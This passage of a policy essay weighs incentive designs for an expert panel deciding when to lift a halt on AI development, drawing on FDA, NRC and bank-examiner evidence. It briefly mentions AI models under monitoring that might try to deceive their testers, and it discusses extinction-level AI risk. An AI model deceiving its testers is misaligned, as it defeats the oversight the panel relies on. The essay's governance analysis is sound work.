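An advocate whose job is to oppose the halt would argue for lifting it even if the models were unsafe. In Leaver's model, officials' bias disappears if all mistakes come to light. A second advocate, with the job of arguing for the halt and equal access to the evidence, would bring more of the panel's mistakes to light. But neither advocate could prove much about a model that nobody had trained.

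### Shielding the experts from blame

The designs so far increase the blame experts face for delay. Governments could instead reduce the blame they face whatever they decide, by giving them long terms, legal immunity or a way to share responsibility.

The draft treaty lets its two governments recall the Director-General at any time. A single ten-year term, with removal only for misconduct, would make the experts less afraid of both governments. Leaver found that electricity commissioners with longer terms opened more reviews, which suggests that job security can make officials more willing to act.

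Protecting officials from dismissal does not always make them less cautious. The Cato Institute article on the FDA reports that more than 99.9% of the agency's 17,000-plus employees have civil service protection against political retaliation, yet it calls them far too timid. One of its examples is a flu vaccine for older people that Italy had used since 1997 but the FDA did not approve until 2015. The article concludes that the agency needs more oversight. But officials who are protected from dismissal can still face a hostile hearing, so the FDA example does not show that they would be as cautious if they had nothing to fear.

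Bank supervisors had the same job security and made the opposite mistake. *Paying Bank Examiners for Performance* (Tung and Henderson, 2012) reports that the examiners who inspected American banks before the 2008 financial crisis had fixed salaries and were hard to dismiss. They spent more than 100,000 hours inspecting Washington Mutual in the three years before it collapsed, and rated it "fundamentally sound" until six days before the collapse. Examiners at many banks found and recorded problems but did not make anyone fix them.

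Drug reviewers who do nothing keep a product off the market, while a risky bank stays open if its examiners don't act. If both groups tend towards inaction, job security may free officials from fear without giving them a reason to act. A halt with no expiry date would stay in place if experts with secure jobs did nothing.

Legal immunity would probably change even less. FDA reviewers are already immune from liability for negligence, and they mostly fear publicity. International officials also usually have immunity for their official acts, so a resumption body would probably start with it. The agreement would need to exclude bribery and concealment from this immunity, because an expert who hid a bad test result should be legally liable.

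#### Shared decisions

A group vote spreads the blame and can improve the decision. If seven experts each judge correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 87% of the time. But if all seven fear being blamed at the same hearing, they share a bias that adding members does not remove.

Outside advisers can share the blame in the same way, but an official who overrules them loses that protection, as the FDA found after approving aducanumab. The NRC is now relying less on its advisers. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC's safety advisory committee will focus on novel designs and important safety issues, partly so the commission can meet its deadlines.

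The commission can also share responsibility with other agencies. Under a rule it completed in October, NRC reviewers can rely on earlier authorisations of the same reactor design by the Departments of Energy and War. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants must still identify any differences from the tested reactor that could affect safety. An AI panel could similarly rely on national testing bodies. That would make approval easier to defend, but every later reviewer could miss a mistake made by the first tester.

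#### Secret votes

Secret votes would protect individual experts most directly. They would also make bribery and threats less effective, since nobody could check whether an expert voted as instructed.

Tung and Henderson describe a drawback of keeping bank inspections confidential, which is done partly so that a bad report does not cause a run on the bank. The public seldom learns that examiners ignored a problem. When an environmental regulator fails to act in a flagrant case, by contrast, people notice and the regulator has to explain itself.

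A panel could keep each member's vote secret but publish the totals, the evidence and the reasons. Outsiders could then find errors in the reasoning without knowing whom to threaten. The panel could release the individual votes after several years, much as the US Federal Reserve publishes transcripts of its interest-rate meetings about five years later. Experts would still care about their reputations, because their votes would eventually become public, but if an accident happened in the first month, the public would not yet know who had voted to lift the halt. If the panel kept its reasons secret as well, the public could not distinguish careful judgement from timidity or corruption.

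### Pay that depends on what happens later

Tung and Henderson want to tie bank examiners' pay to results. Each examiner would receive "phantom" securities, which are promises to pay whatever the bank's real debt and shares are worth in three to five years. The examiner would lose money if the bank took excessive risks, which would lower the value of its debt, or if the examiner stifled the bank, which would lower the value of its shares. Because examiners had been too lenient, most of the phantom securities would track debt. Examiners would also get a bonus for closing a failing bank early enough to limit the deposit insurance fund's losses.

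This scheme elegantly penalises both errors and lets investors set the size of each penalty, but an examiner has little influence on a bank's share price in an ordinary year. Tung and Henderson reply that the pay needs to matter only when a bank is in danger, which is when the value of its debt falls. Rasmusen (2011) raised a more basic objection to a draft of the proposal, that examiners may simply follow their agency's policy. If so, the bonus should go to whoever sets the policy.

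There is good evidence that performance pay changes what officials do, but less evidence that it improves their decisions. *Escaping Pay-for-Performance* (Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz, 2025) used records of 30,000 employees to study nine American financial agencies that introduced performance pay between 1981 and 2006, comparing each with agencies that had not yet done so. Regulators produced 75% more new regulatory documents than the average, but voluntary departures rose by 43% to 57%. Those who left earned starting salaries 53% to 69% higher than people who left the comparison agencies.

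Employees were more likely to leave when they thought the evaluations were opaque. Those who seemed most committed to public service, for example because they had taken a large pay cut to join, were more likely to stay. Chen and colleagues did not measure the quality of the extra documents, which matters most for an AI panel. The bonuses were also based on managers' ratings, not on outcomes years later.

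For AI, the scheme fails in the case that matters most, a disaster that kills everyone. Suppose each expert would receive $1 million if the panel lifted the halt and nothing went wrong for ten years, but would pay a $20 million penalty after a disaster. If the risk of disaster were 10% and people would survive it, lifting the halt would cost each expert $1.1 million on average. If the disaster would kill everyone, nobody would collect the penalty, however large, and each expert would instead gain $900,000 on average. The experts would then expect to gain from lifting the halt at any risk short of certainty. Market prices would not help either, because investors have no reason to pay for insurance against an event that would kill them too.

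If governments paid the experts in advance and took nothing back, the experts' pay would not depend on the outcome. A more promising approach is to score experts on predictions that someone will be alive to check, such as whether a model in a monitored facility will try to deceive its testers. Experts would then lose standing for either exaggerating or understating the danger.

Even this would take time. Suppose a neutral expert puts the risk of an incident at 0.5% a month and a frightened one puts it at 2%. Over 200 months, or almost 17 years, the first expects one incident and the second expects four, and the actual count could still fail to show which expert was right. Testing many models at once would speed this up, but success at predicting small incidents might not carry over to predicting a catastrophe.

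### Which designs correct the bias

An incentive scheme corrects the bias if it makes experts care about wrongly lifting the halt and wrongly keeping it in proportion to the harm each does. Rewarding experts for lifting the halt whether or not that is wise merely pushes them towards approval.

| Design | Likely effect on a panel that fears blame |
|---|---|
| Duty to weigh both errors | Corrects the bias if someone enforces it evenly; with deadlines and fee caps, pushes towards approval |
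| Published estimates of both errors | Corrects the bias, as far as the estimates are sound |
| Published estimates of delay only | Pushes towards approval |
| One advocate for lifting | Pushes towards approval, unless another argues the opposite case |
| Long terms and immunity | Reduce fear but leave inaction as the easy choice |
| Secret votes with published reasons | Reduce fear while leaving the reasoning open to criticism |
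| Pay tied to later outcomes | Corrects the bias for harms people survive; pushes towards approval where extinction is possible |

The harm from an incentive design that overcorrects depends on the stakes. If wrongful delay and wrongful approval are equally harmful, a panel that fears delay 20 times too much does as much damage as one that fears approval 20 times too much. The two errors are roughly equal for many drugs, so a crude push towards approval might be a reasonable response to a timid regulator.

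The earlier example of an AI halt is very different, because lifting it too early causes 8 billion deaths and keeping it needlessly causes 8 million. A panel that fears wrongful approval 20 times too much keeps the halt at some risks where it should lift it, but each such decision adds at most about 8 million expected deaths. A panel that fears wrongful delay 20 times too much lifts the halt at any risk below about 2%, and near that level its mistake adds nearly 150 million expected deaths. The safest choices are therefore two-sided estimates and secret votes with published reasons, because neither gives the experts a personal reward for lifting the halt.
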